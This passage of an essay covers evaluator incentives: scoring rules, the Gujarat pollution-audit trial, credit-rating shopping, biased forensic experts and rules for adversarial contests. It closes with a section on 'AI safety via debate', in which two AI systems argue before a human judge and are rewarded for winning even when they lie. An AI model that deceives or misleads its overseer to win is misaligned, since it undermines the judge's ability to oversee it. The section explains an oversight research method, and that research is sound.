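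A cruder rule would cost her about a quarter as much. Suppose he has to give either a warning or an all-clear, and she pays 7.14 for a warning that proves right, 1.79 for an all-clear that proves right, and nothing if he is wrong. Without testing, he expects 1.43 whichever he chooses. If he tests and reports honestly, he expects 2.43, and the extra 1 again just covers the cost of the test. This rule is cheaper because it pays him less for what everyone already knew. But she learns only whether he thinks the risk is above or below 20 percent.

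*Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the quadratic rule and the logarithmic rule, another popular choice, each give the strongest incentive to gather information in some settings. The maximum payment the regulator needs to offer also depends on the question. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) shows that the smallest maximum enough to motivate work on a single task is 2*c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of the work and *p* its chance of success. For a yes-or-no question with even odds and the same test as above, that is 2.86. The maximum in the earlier example is higher, at 7.14, because faults are rarer.

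Proper scoring rules are normally designed for people who care only about their average pay. Under the quadratic rule above, a report of 50 percent earns 7.50 whatever happens, so someone who dislikes risk will move his report towards 50 percent. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) looks for rules that keep such a person honest and give him the strongest reason to become informed.

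A more serious problem is that if the regulator keeps a product off the market because of a warning, nobody may ever learn whether the warning was justified. In Dur and Swank's 2001 model, the policymaker sees how a project turns out only if she goes ahead with it, so she has to pay the consultant a fixed amount for advice against it. If the regulator learned the truth only one time in ten, whatever the evaluator reported, she would have to multiply her payments by ten, which would bring the payment for a correct warning to 71. If she never learns the truth, she may have to compare one evaluator's report with another's, an approach known as peer prediction.

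### Reputation

An evaluator who wants more work in future has some reason to be accurate even if his current fee is flat. Tirole explains this with a model by Holmstrom in which a manager's results depend on his talent and effort, and his future wage depends on how talented he seems. The manager works hard to look talented. Employers expect this and allow for it, so they don't overestimate his talent, but they would underestimate it if he worked less than they expected. In the simplest version of the model, he works exactly as hard as he should if he cares as much about the future as the present, and less hard if he is impatient.

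Tirole says that concern for his career will motivate an expert only if the people who decide his future can see his results, those results help predict how good he will be at later jobs, he is patient, and proving himself doesn't demand too much of him. Evaluators often fail the first condition, because a fault they miss may not come to light for years, if ever.

In the worked example, a test lowers the chance of passing an unsafe product by 14 percentage points. If half of all missed faults later come to light, each discovered fault must cost the evaluator 14.3 in future earnings to make the test worthwhile without a bonus. If reporting a fault also costs him repeat business worth 5, the required loss rises to 24.3. A good reputation with the public can therefore conflict with a good reputation with manufacturers, and the evaluator's incentives depend heavily on who hires him next. Researchers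 have since tested this on real auditors by changing who chooses and pays them.

Reputation also rewards only the work that people look at. In a variant that Tirole developed with Dewatripont, effort makes differences in talent visible. If nobody expects an official to put effort into a task, people learn nothing about his talent from the results, so he has no reason to make the effort. Several outcomes are possible, depending on what everyone expects. Evaluators might compete to find dramatic faults and neglect dull ones simply because clients judge them by the dramatic ones.

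Finally, an evaluator may hide a bias to protect his reputation. Pavesi and Scotti (2017) find in *Good Lies* that an expert may report truthfully if he cares enough about seeming skilled and unbiased. The decision-maker then gets better advice now, but she learns how able he is without learning whether he is biased. She may therefore choose worse experts later than if he had sometimes lied and revealed his bias.

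## Evidence from auditors, rating agencies and expert witnesses

The best test of these ideas on working evaluators took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required factories that might pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the factory's wastewater and air emissions, and reports to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Traditionally, the factory chose and paid the auditor. The regulator could strike off an auditor for filing a false report, but it trusted the reports so little that it barely looked at them.

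*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes this market before the researchers tried to change it. Auditors and factories told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Factories that disclosed what they paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements in their reports.

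### A trial with 473 factories

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to study all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the assignment. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

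Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the re-measured levels in both groups. The table uses their estimates. Its last row assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, so it gives the smallest possible share of false readings.

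| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of the auditors' "within the limit" readings that were false | 34% | 8% |

Under the old rules, if a factory's reported reading for a pollutant was within the limit, there was at least a one in three chance that the true level was over it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

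The false readings tended to fall just inside the limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors under the old rules put 73 percent of factories at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The re-checks found only 19 percent of factories in that range and 59 percent over the limit, so the pattern was not mainly due to factories aiming just under the limit to save money on filters. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Under the new rules they still put 39 percent of factories in this range, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks, so some of them were still making up results.

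### What made the auditors more honest

The trial introduced the changes as a package, so the random choice of factories shows that the package worked but not which parts mattered. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, but some of their other comparisons narrow down the explanations.

Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. Replacing bad auditors with good ones therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Nor does auditors being better off overall, since the extra money would have affected their work under both sets of rules.

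Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution from the beginning, a year before the accuracy bonus started. When it did, their readings rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result. Every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so the rise might be due to something else that changed then.

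The bonus was probably too small to have worked alone. The highest pay was 17,500 rupees more than the lowest, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that visiting a factory and taking the samples cost about 26,000. An auditor who cared only about that year's fee would have made more money by inventing readings and accepting the lowest rate. Those who did the work presumably also wanted to keep getting audits, or feared losing their licence.

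Tentative evidence suggests that the re-checks mattered too. When the colleges began to re-measure factories still under the old rules, audit firms that had recently had a client re-checked became more accurate at those factories, apparently because they realised that someone might check them there as well.

The parts probably also depended on each other. If nobody re-checks the readings, a factory can secretly pay its assigned auditor. If factories choose their auditors, an auditor gains from being known as lenient even if he is sometimes re-checked. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs won't take the samples, no matter who assigned him.

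### Less pollution, but only from the worst polluters

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the factories under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

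The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were mostly far above it. Honest audits changed what factories did only where the regulator was prepared to act on them, and it was much more likely to act against the worst polluters. When its own inspectors found a factory at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's electricity or water over 70 percent of the time. It did so less than 10 percent of the time when a factory was less than 50 percent over the limit.

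The size of the average reduction depends on a few factories that were extremely dirty under the old rules. Capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because the same factories had a record of violations. They also estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

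### What India did next

The regulator approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit system, didn't agree to them until 2015. Since then, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits whom. The fee is also fixed in advance.

The re-checks did not continue after the trial. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the trial, reports that officials were still reviewing the audits themselves in 2019 instead of sending anyone to re-measure. It suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this. The trial doesn't show how well random assignment and fixed fees work without re-checks, and the argument about side payments gives some reason to doubt that they work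 well. Pollution boards in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the Gujarat system but hadn't adopted it by 2019.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that set up a register of private environmental auditors. One rule requires random assignment, but another lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among the auditors' duties, which seems to let the factory pick its auditor, as in the old arrangement. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. The National Productivity Council, a body under the commerce ministry, is responsible for certifying auditors and monitoring their work, as Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit* reports.

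These details have come to matter more. *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining*, a June 2026 news report, describes third-party audits as now mandatory for industries. Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape* reports that the environment ministry also decided in 2026 to let registered private auditors visit factories and verify compliance. Under the same changes, a factory's operating permit stays valid until the authorities cancel it, so they no longer have to re-examine the factory at regular renewals. More now depends on inspections and audits, which gives factories a stronger reason to influence their auditors.

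### Shopping for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The borrower, known as the issuer, usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating, much as factories in Gujarat used to hire their auditors.

An issuer can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency's estimate of a bond's grade has a typical error of one notch, and errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. If the issuer asks two agencies and publishes the better rating, it will be 0.56 notches too high on average. If the issuer asks three and publishes the best, it will be 0.85 notches too high. For a complicated security whose ratings have a typical error of three notches, the best of three would be about 2.5 notches too high. Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked, but they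 may not, just as a judge may not know how many experts a plaintiff consulted.

Shopping also gives agencies a reason to be lenient, since a strict one loses customers, so more competition could make ratings worse. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined this by following the growth of Fitch into a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P, which had long dominated the industry. As Fitch's market share grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P went up, became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and got worse at predicting defaults.

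The last two findings are more worrying because the ratings became worse at separating safe borrowers from risky ones. If the agencies had only raised every rating by a notch, investors could have corrected for it by subtracting a notch.

But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) accounted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. So it remains uncertain whether competition made corporate ratings more generous.

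The evidence on ratings of government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings from 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient to win business. The study also finds that pressure from regulators made agencies less tempted to inflate ratings.

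Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite test the effect of the issuer's money more directly. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The agencies may have differed in other ways, but it is harder to see why those differences would grow with the business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, securities backed by pools of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them, and the difference between their assessments predicted later downgrades.

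Having investors pay for ratings would not remove every conflict of interest. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a 2007 Moody's memo complaining that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Issuers want high ratings, and investors who already own a bond don't want it downgraded.

Reforms in the United States have mostly let those being evaluated keep choosing their evaluators. In 2008 the New York attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront. An agency that is paid whether or not the issuer likes the rating loses less by being strict, but the issuer can still take its next bond to a more generous competitor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform law didn't include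 this.

### Experts who were told which side they were on

In Gujarat and in the ratings market, the evaluators had money at stake. Experts may also favour a side simply because they are working for it. This is hard to detect in real trials because an expert who supports his side may have drifted towards it without noticing or may be slanting his testimony for money. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that he may also have been hired because he already held an unusual opinion.

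In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues found a way to distinguish between some of these explanations. They offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on the tests used to assess "sexually violent predators", a legal category in some American states for offenders considered likely to commit further sexual crimes. In return, the experts agreed to do some paid consulting. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. In all, 108 experts scored the same four offenders from genuine case files, using two standard risk-assessment tools.

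Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest differences were about 0.85 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two tools.

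The researchers assigned each expert to a side, so lawyers picking sympathetic experts can't explain the difference. They also paid the experts for their work, whatever scores they gave. Big Think contrasts this with crime laboratories in parts of the United States that receive money when their findings lead to guilty verdicts. Some of the experts may still have hoped to please a future client, so the experiment doesn't prove that the bias was entirely unconscious. In an interview for Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie suggests that most experts don't notice their bias, because "nobody thinks they're the hired gun".

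Real trials probably add to this bias, since lawyers can also choose among experts. But every expert in the experiment believed that one side had hired him, so the results don't show how far each group's scores were from a neutral expert's. If both groups were equally far off in opposite directions, a judge who heard one expert from each side could cancel the bias by averaging their scores. If only one side could afford an expert, she would have no opposing score to offset the bias.

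### How well the theory predicted these results

The Gujarat trial strongly supports the prediction that evaluators will favour whoever can hire them again. It also complicates the distinction between hard and soft evidence. Nobody checked pollution readings under the old rules, so although they looked like hard evidence, they were really unverified claims, and auditors treated them as such.

The trial supports paying evaluators for accuracy, and it suggests that even a flat fee can work if evaluators expect checks and have future work to lose. It can't show how strong an accuracy reward should be, because it didn't test a flat fee without checks or vary the size of the bonus.

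Rewarding accuracy was also unusually easy in Gujarat, because a second team could measure the same chimney a few days later. But a bond may take years to default, and if a court keeps an offender locked up because of a high risk score, he has no chance to show that the score was wrong. In both cases, random assignment is easier to copy than the accuracy bonus. Even random assignment can have a drawback when evaluators need a long time to get to know a client, as financial auditors do, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for several years at a time.

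Murrie's experiment suggests that the models of advocates leave out a cause of advocacy. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, experts become advocates because of how they are paid, but in the experiment it was enough to tell them who their client was. A decision-maker might therefore get advocates without paying for verdicts. But the result also means that a flat fee won't keep an expert neutral if he knows who hired him.

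None of these studies tests the main claim about advocates, that two opposed experts will search for evidence more thoroughly than one neutral investigator. The auditors in Gujarat had no opponents, and rating agencies compete for the same customers instead of arguing for opposite sides. Murrie's experts worked for opposite sides, but they scored files that someone else had put together.

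## Rules for running a contest between advocates

A decision-maker who lets two advocates argue must also choose the rules. She can have them search for evidence at the same time or in turn, let each question the other, and announce in advance what counts as winning. Economists long studied a cruder choice, between having the parties gather the facts (the *adversarial* system) and having the judge do it (the *inquisitorial* system).

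The economist Gordon Tullock thought the adversarial system wasteful, because the side in the wrong spends money misleading the court. If each side spends $50,000, half of the $100,000 is spent hiding the truth, whereas a judge who spent the same sum on her own investigation would use all of it to look for the truth. Richard Posner, a legal scholar and federal judge, defended the system. He argued that the parties have a strong reason to look for evidence because they gain or lose a great deal from the ruling, while a salaried judge gains nothing from another week's work.

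Later models give some support to both. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compare a neutral judge who averages a sample of the evidence with one who weighs the most favourable piece from each of two better-informed parties. Neither method is always better. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains find that adversarial trials achieve a given level of justice at a lower cost, but that each side's spending depends on its wealth.

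### Laboratory comparisons

In one of the first experiments, in 1972, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and a colleague found that people relied less on a prejudice they already held when two presenters, one for each side, gave them the facts instead of a single presenter. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) report the result in a review of such experiments. But the experiment simulated only the presentation of evidence, so it provides little evidence about who would be better at searching for it.

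In 2000, Michael Block and his co-authors had people play a referee and two parties. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled what information came out and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses. The inquisitorial version revealed more and led to more accurate decisions when only the party that deserved to lose knew the damaging fact. The adversarial version did better when the other party had some hint of what its opponent was hiding.

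Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at the cases in which the decisive fact never came out. Shin's theory predicts that the adversarial system will do better in these cases if one party is better informed, because the judge can learn from that party's silence. But in the experiment, the inquisitorial referees were more accurate. The adversarial referees tended to split the stake equally, so they may not have drawn the inference from silence that Shin's argument relies on.

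Guerra and colleagues tested Tullock's complaint about cost with 234 students in Lausanne, who played doctors and patients in malpractice suits worth 100 points. Both sides chose how much to spend, and the bigger spender won, but the side in the right had a head start of 20 points in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one. The larger head start represented a judge who does more of the work herself. When the parties could not settle out of court, they spent an average of 53 points each in the adversarial version and 41 in the inquisitorial one. The theory had predicted 40 and 15. Spending was therefore lower in the inquisitorial version, as Tullock argued, but the saving was only about half as large as predicted. The larger head start also rests on the assumption that a judge who investigates will lean towards the truth, which is part of what Posner doubted.

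*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) is more useful for choosing rules, because its experiments kept the two opposed experts and changed the conditions under which they spoke. The 324 participants answered maths problems with two possible answers, earning 50 cents for each correct answer and losing 50 cents for each wrong one. Two of them acted as experts, who saw the correct answer and told the others which one to choose. One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for every listener who answered wrongly. The listeners knew how the experts were paid, but not which expert was which.

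In theory, the listeners should have ignored both experts. Competition alone did tend not to improve their answers overall, but they did better when both experts told the truth, apparently because they took agreement as a sign of honesty. Other rules helped much more:

| Rule added to the competition | Effect on the experts' honesty | Effect on the listeners' answers |
|---|---|---|
| $15 fine for lying | 44 percent more likely to tell the truth | 56 percent more likely to be correct |
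| $1 fine for lying | no significant difference from the $15 fine | better |
| 50 percent chance that the experimenter corrects a lie | none | better |
| The same, plus a $1 or $2 fine if caught | more honest | better |
| Experts exchange up to three rounds of reasons | none | better |

The $1 fine worked surprisingly well, given that an expert could earn $5.50 by misleading a typical group of 11 listeners. In the last row, where the experts exchanged reasons, the one who gained from wrong answers always lied and the other never did, yet the listeners still chose better. Listeners can check reasons about a maths problem for themselves, but they often can't check a toxicologist's reasons. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) also found, in *Competition in the Courtroom*, that competing testimony alone does not bring unsophisticated listeners up to the level of sophisticated ones.

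These experiments don't settle the main dispute between Tullock and Posner, because the experimenters either supplied the evidence or left it out. Participants in *Information Gatekeepers* did have to pay for evidence, and, much as theory predicts, they gathered more when it was cheap for them and expensive for their opponent. But they were all adversaries, so there was no neutral investigator to compare them with.

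### Searching in turn

When advocates are paid according to the decision, the order in which they search affects how much they cost. In the earlier example from Beniers and colleagues, where a period's work costs 1, each advocate earned a rent of about 4.1 when both searched at the same time over two periods.

Suppose instead that the advocate for a tighter limit searches first, for one period, and earns 4.76 if the regulator tightens it. The regulator writes the opponent's contract only after the first advocate has finished. If he found evidence, she will tighten the limit unless the opponent also finds evidence, so she promises the opponent 3.33 if the limit stays the same. If he found nothing, she promises the opponent 3.33 if she relaxes the limit. In both cases the opponent can earn the money only by finding evidence, so the regulator is in effect paying for evidence, although the contract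 mentions only the decision. She pays each advocate 1 on average, and neither earns any rent.

The drawback is that each cause now gets one period of research instead of two. In the example, one period uncovers 60 percent of the evidence that exists and two periods uncover 84 percent. The regulator could give each advocate two periods, but then she would have to wait four periods to decide. Each advocate would also earn some rent again, because one who found nothing in the first period has only a 17 percent chance of finding evidence in the second, and the reward needed to keep him working is more than he needed at the start. His rent would be about 0.75, still far below 4.1.

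Beniers and colleagues show that both advocates will put off their work if the regulator lets them search at the same time and writes a new contract as soon as one of them finds something. If both find evidence in the first period, the limit stays the same and neither earns anything. If one holds back while the other finds something, the regulator will offer the one who waited 5.83 to restore the status quo. In the example, waiting gains him about 0.5 on average. The regulator could avoid this by making the offer to a third expert. Otherwise, if both advocates are to search at the same time, she does better to commit to a single contract at the start.

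She has less to do when the advocates search in turn. As in the basic model, she has to recognise good evidence, but otherwise she only has to wait for the second advocate and pay what she promised. Most European governments use a similar sequence for their budgets, in which spending ministries make their case first and the finance ministry then looks for cuts.

Emons and Fluet find that when reporting is costly, a judge may get a better outcome by barring one party from reporting.

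### Cross-examination

John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a famous treatise on evidence, called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Critics reply that a skilled lawyer can make an honest witness look like a liar. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) provides a model in which both claims can be true.

In the solvent version of the model, a worker sues his employer before a judge who initially thinks each side is equally likely to be right. There is always one study to find, which is right 70 percent of the time. Half the time there is also a tissue analysis, which settles the question. A party whose search succeeds finds everything there is. If the worker finds a study that supports him and an analysis that doesn't, he shows only the study. Unless the employer has also found the analysis and produces it, the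 judge will rule for the worker, because there may well be no analysis. If neither side shows her anything, the worker loses.

The employer's lawyer may now question a worker who has shown only the study. The answers give the judge some indication of whether the worker is hiding something, but no new information about the solvent. The lawyer chooses how tough the questioning is, and tougher questioning makes more workers look dishonest and so fail, whether or not they are honest. He wants as many as possible to fail, as long as the judge will still rule against those who do. He therefore makes the questioning tougher until the judge is exactly undecided about a worker who fails, because the employer wins when the judge is undecided.

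At that point, half the workers who fail have valid claims. Ruling against all of them is no more accurate than ruling for all of them, so the questioning only replaces some wrong rulings for the worker with an equal number of wrong rulings for the employer.

The parties respond by searching less. The employer can rely on his lawyer's questions instead of looking for the analysis, and the worker has less to gain from evidence that questioning may discredit. The table shows Fluet and Lanzi's main numerical example. The two rows of wrong rulings are calculated from their figures. They count wrong rulings in cases where the worker showed only the study, per 10,000 disputes in which the worker's search succeeded.

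| | No questioning | Cross-examination only | Cross-examination and re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the worker's search succeeds | 86% | 79% | 84% |
| Chance that the employer's search succeeds | 50% | 31% | 41% |
| Wrong rulings for the worker | 1,123 | 498 | 915 |
| Wrong rulings for the employer | 0 | 770 | 84 |
| Correct rulings in all disputes | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

The last column adds *re-examination*, in which the worker's own lawyer questions him again. If the worker failed narrowly, a few more questions can show the judge that he is probably honest. The employer's lawyer expects this, so he avoids questions that would mostly trip up honest people. With cross-examination alone, 44 percent of honest workers and 85 percent of those hiding something fail. With re-examination, the figures are 5 and 55 percent. For given evidence, the rulings are as accurate as if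 the judge had chosen the questions herself.

Even with re-examination, both parties search less than they would without any questioning. In this example, the judge is still more accurate than without questioning, though by less than one percentage point, and the parties spend about 10 percent less in total. The gain in accuracy isn't guaranteed. Fluet and Lanzi also try a kind of questioning that is equally good at telling honest from dishonest workers overall but makes both kinds of worker look suspicious more often. Correct rulings then fall to 71.7 percent with cross-examination alone and 76.0 percent when re-examination is added, so the judge would do better to allow no questions.

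Fluet and Lanzi find the same overall pattern when the employer's lawyer is too scrupulous to attack a worker he knows to be honest. They conclude that a court should either forbid cross-examination or allow it along with re-examination or a substitute for re-examination, such as questions from the judge. Under a similar proposal for American campus hearings on sexual assault, the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most useful ones.

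The judge in this model rules for whichever side seems more likely to be right once the questioning is over, so she doesn't have to commit to a verdict in advance. But the parties must know the rules of questioning before they start searching, and she must know how often an honest witness would fail under questioning. If she underestimates this, a tough cross-examiner can mislead her, as the critics fear.

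### Announcing what will count as winning

A judge who can commit to a rule in advance may be able to learn which side has more evidence without seeing most of it. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, give the example of a politician who wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has usually helped or harmed productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but she doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists who know the history well argue for opposite sides, and she has time to check only four cases from each.

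Both economists can easily produce four good cases, so she learns nothing by asking for four. But suppose she announces that she will prefer cases from countries whose names have seven letters. This criterion has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to meet it, so an arbitrary demand like this helps her judge how many cases each side has to choose from.

A random ranking does this more systematically. Suppose the politician publishes a random ranking of every case that either economist might cite. Each economist then cites one case, and the one whose case ranks higher wins. Each cites the highest-ranked case that supports his side, so the side with the top-ranked case wins. Each of the 40 cases is equally likely to rank first, so the side with 8 cases wins 20 percent of the time.

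She can do much better by ranking sets of cases. The weaker side can form 70 sets of four from its 8 cases, and the stronger side can form 35,960 from its 32. If she ranks all 36,030 sets, the weaker side wins only if one of its sets ranks highest, which happens about 0.2 percent of the time by Heckett and Conitzer's formula.

| Cases each side must cite | Sets open to the side with 8 | Sets open to the side with 32 | Chance that the wrong side wins |
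|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| 2 | 28 | 496 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 56 | 4,960 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 70 | 35,960 | 0.19% |

The rule works much less well in a close contest. If the split were 22 to 18, the side with 18 would win 45 percent of the time with single cases and 29 percent with sets of four.

In general, if the side that should win has at least *m* possible arguments and the other has at most *n*, a random ranking picks the wrong side at most *n*/(*m* + *n*) of the time. An argument here is whatever a side submits, such as a set of four cases. Heckett and Conitzer also construct contests in which no rule can get the error below *n*/(2*m*). So when the advocates don't know each other's evidence, no rule can guarantee less than about half the error of a random ranking.

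If the advocates know each other's evidence, the politician can use a more elaborate rule. She marks about one set in 220 at random for each side, and a marked set beats an unmarked one. For every pair of marked sets, she decides the winner in advance by coin flip and publishes the results. The stronger side will have about 160 marked sets and the weaker side usually none or one, so the stronger side can almost certainly find a marked set that beats whatever its opponent might submit. Heckett and Conitzer show that the error in their example is at most 0.0035 percent. As the ratio of *m* to *n* grows, the error under this type of rule falls faster than one divided by any fixed power of the ratio.

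Knowing the opponent's evidence can matter more than having more of one's own. Suppose three arguments beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. If the side that should win always holds only the argument that beats its opponent's, it never loses. But if it holds all three and doesn't know which one its opponent has, any rule for deciding the contest picks the wrong side at least one time in six.

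Finding the best rule can be very hard. The time needed to calculate how often a given rule will go wrong grows manageably with the size of the problem. But Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether there is a rule that never goes wrong is *NP-complete*, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on large problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A decision-maker will usually have to settle for a good rule like the random ranking. Even that is unwieldy, because the politician knows of 200 historical periods that the economists might cite, so she would have to rank about 129 million combinations of side and set. She would need a formula to generate the ranking, and the economists would need to be able to find their best sets under it.

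She would also have to stick to the rule. Suppose the economist who wins under the rule cites four obscure cases and the loser cites four from countries much like her own. She may be tempted to decide for the loser. If the economists expect this, they will choose the cases that impress her most, and she will no longer be able to infer from their choices which side has more cases. The rule also relies on the number of cases being a good guide to the truth, which is plausible for past wage increases but less so if one strong study outweighs ten weak ones.

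Finally, she must be able to check what the advocates show her. In Heckett and Conitzer's example, an economist loses at once if any of his cases turns out not to support him. The judge in *Dueling Experts* sometimes mistakes bad evidence for good, or good for bad. Experts without good evidence therefore fabricate some, and the two always contradict each other, but the judge still receives whatever good evidence exists. Such mistakes would do more harm under a random ranking. If the politician overlooked one false case in ten, the weaker side could include one false case with three genuine ones. That would give it 10,752 more sets to choose from and raise its chance of winning from 0.2 percent to about 2 percent.

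## Debate between AI systems

Developers often train an AI system by rewarding it for answers that people approve of. This stops working when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a remedy called *debate*, in which two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know far less than either system, then decides which one won. Each system earns its reward only by winning, whether or not its answer is true.

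Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The user can judge that claim without hearing every argument about both places. The first system would have used a better reply if it had one, so the user also learns from where the argument stops. Irving and colleagues hope that debate will favour the truth because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they treat this as a claim to test.

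The two systems are advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's sense, because their rewards depend only on the verdict. But those rewards are numbers in a training program, so using two advocates instead of one neutral investigator saves no money. Once a system is trained, generating another argument takes almost no compute, so the scarce resource is the judge's ability to check what she hears.

The case for debate therefore rests mostly on each system disclosing what the other hides. The debaters are often copies of one model, so each tends to know what the other is hiding. Milgrom and Roberts showed that an opponent is most useful when it has this knowledge, provided the judge can verify what it shows her. Irving and colleagues set the same condition, since two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if neither can show the coin.

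*AI Safety via Debate* reports one experiment, in which a program tried to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. The program's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two competing systems chose which pixels to reveal. The pixels were hard evidence, since neither system could alter them. The two accuracy figures don't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent rather than from having any help in choosing pixels.

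### How a short debate can settle a long calculation

A judge can sometimes settle a question that she could never work through herself. Irving and colleagues give counting prime numbers as one example. There are 172 primes below 1,024. If a system claims there are 173, the judge asks it how many are in each half of the range. If its answers add up to 173, at least one must be wrong, because the true figures are 97 and 75. Its opponent points to a half with a wrong count, the system splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and the process repeats. After ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A range a billion times longer would add only about 30 rounds.

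Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both systems debate perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If a single system proposed an answer and the judge checked it, she could decide only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

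The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, the opponent has to identify which half contains the wrong count, so it must be able to count the primes itself. A real system may detect that a claim is false without being able to locate the mistake.

### When neither side can find the flaw

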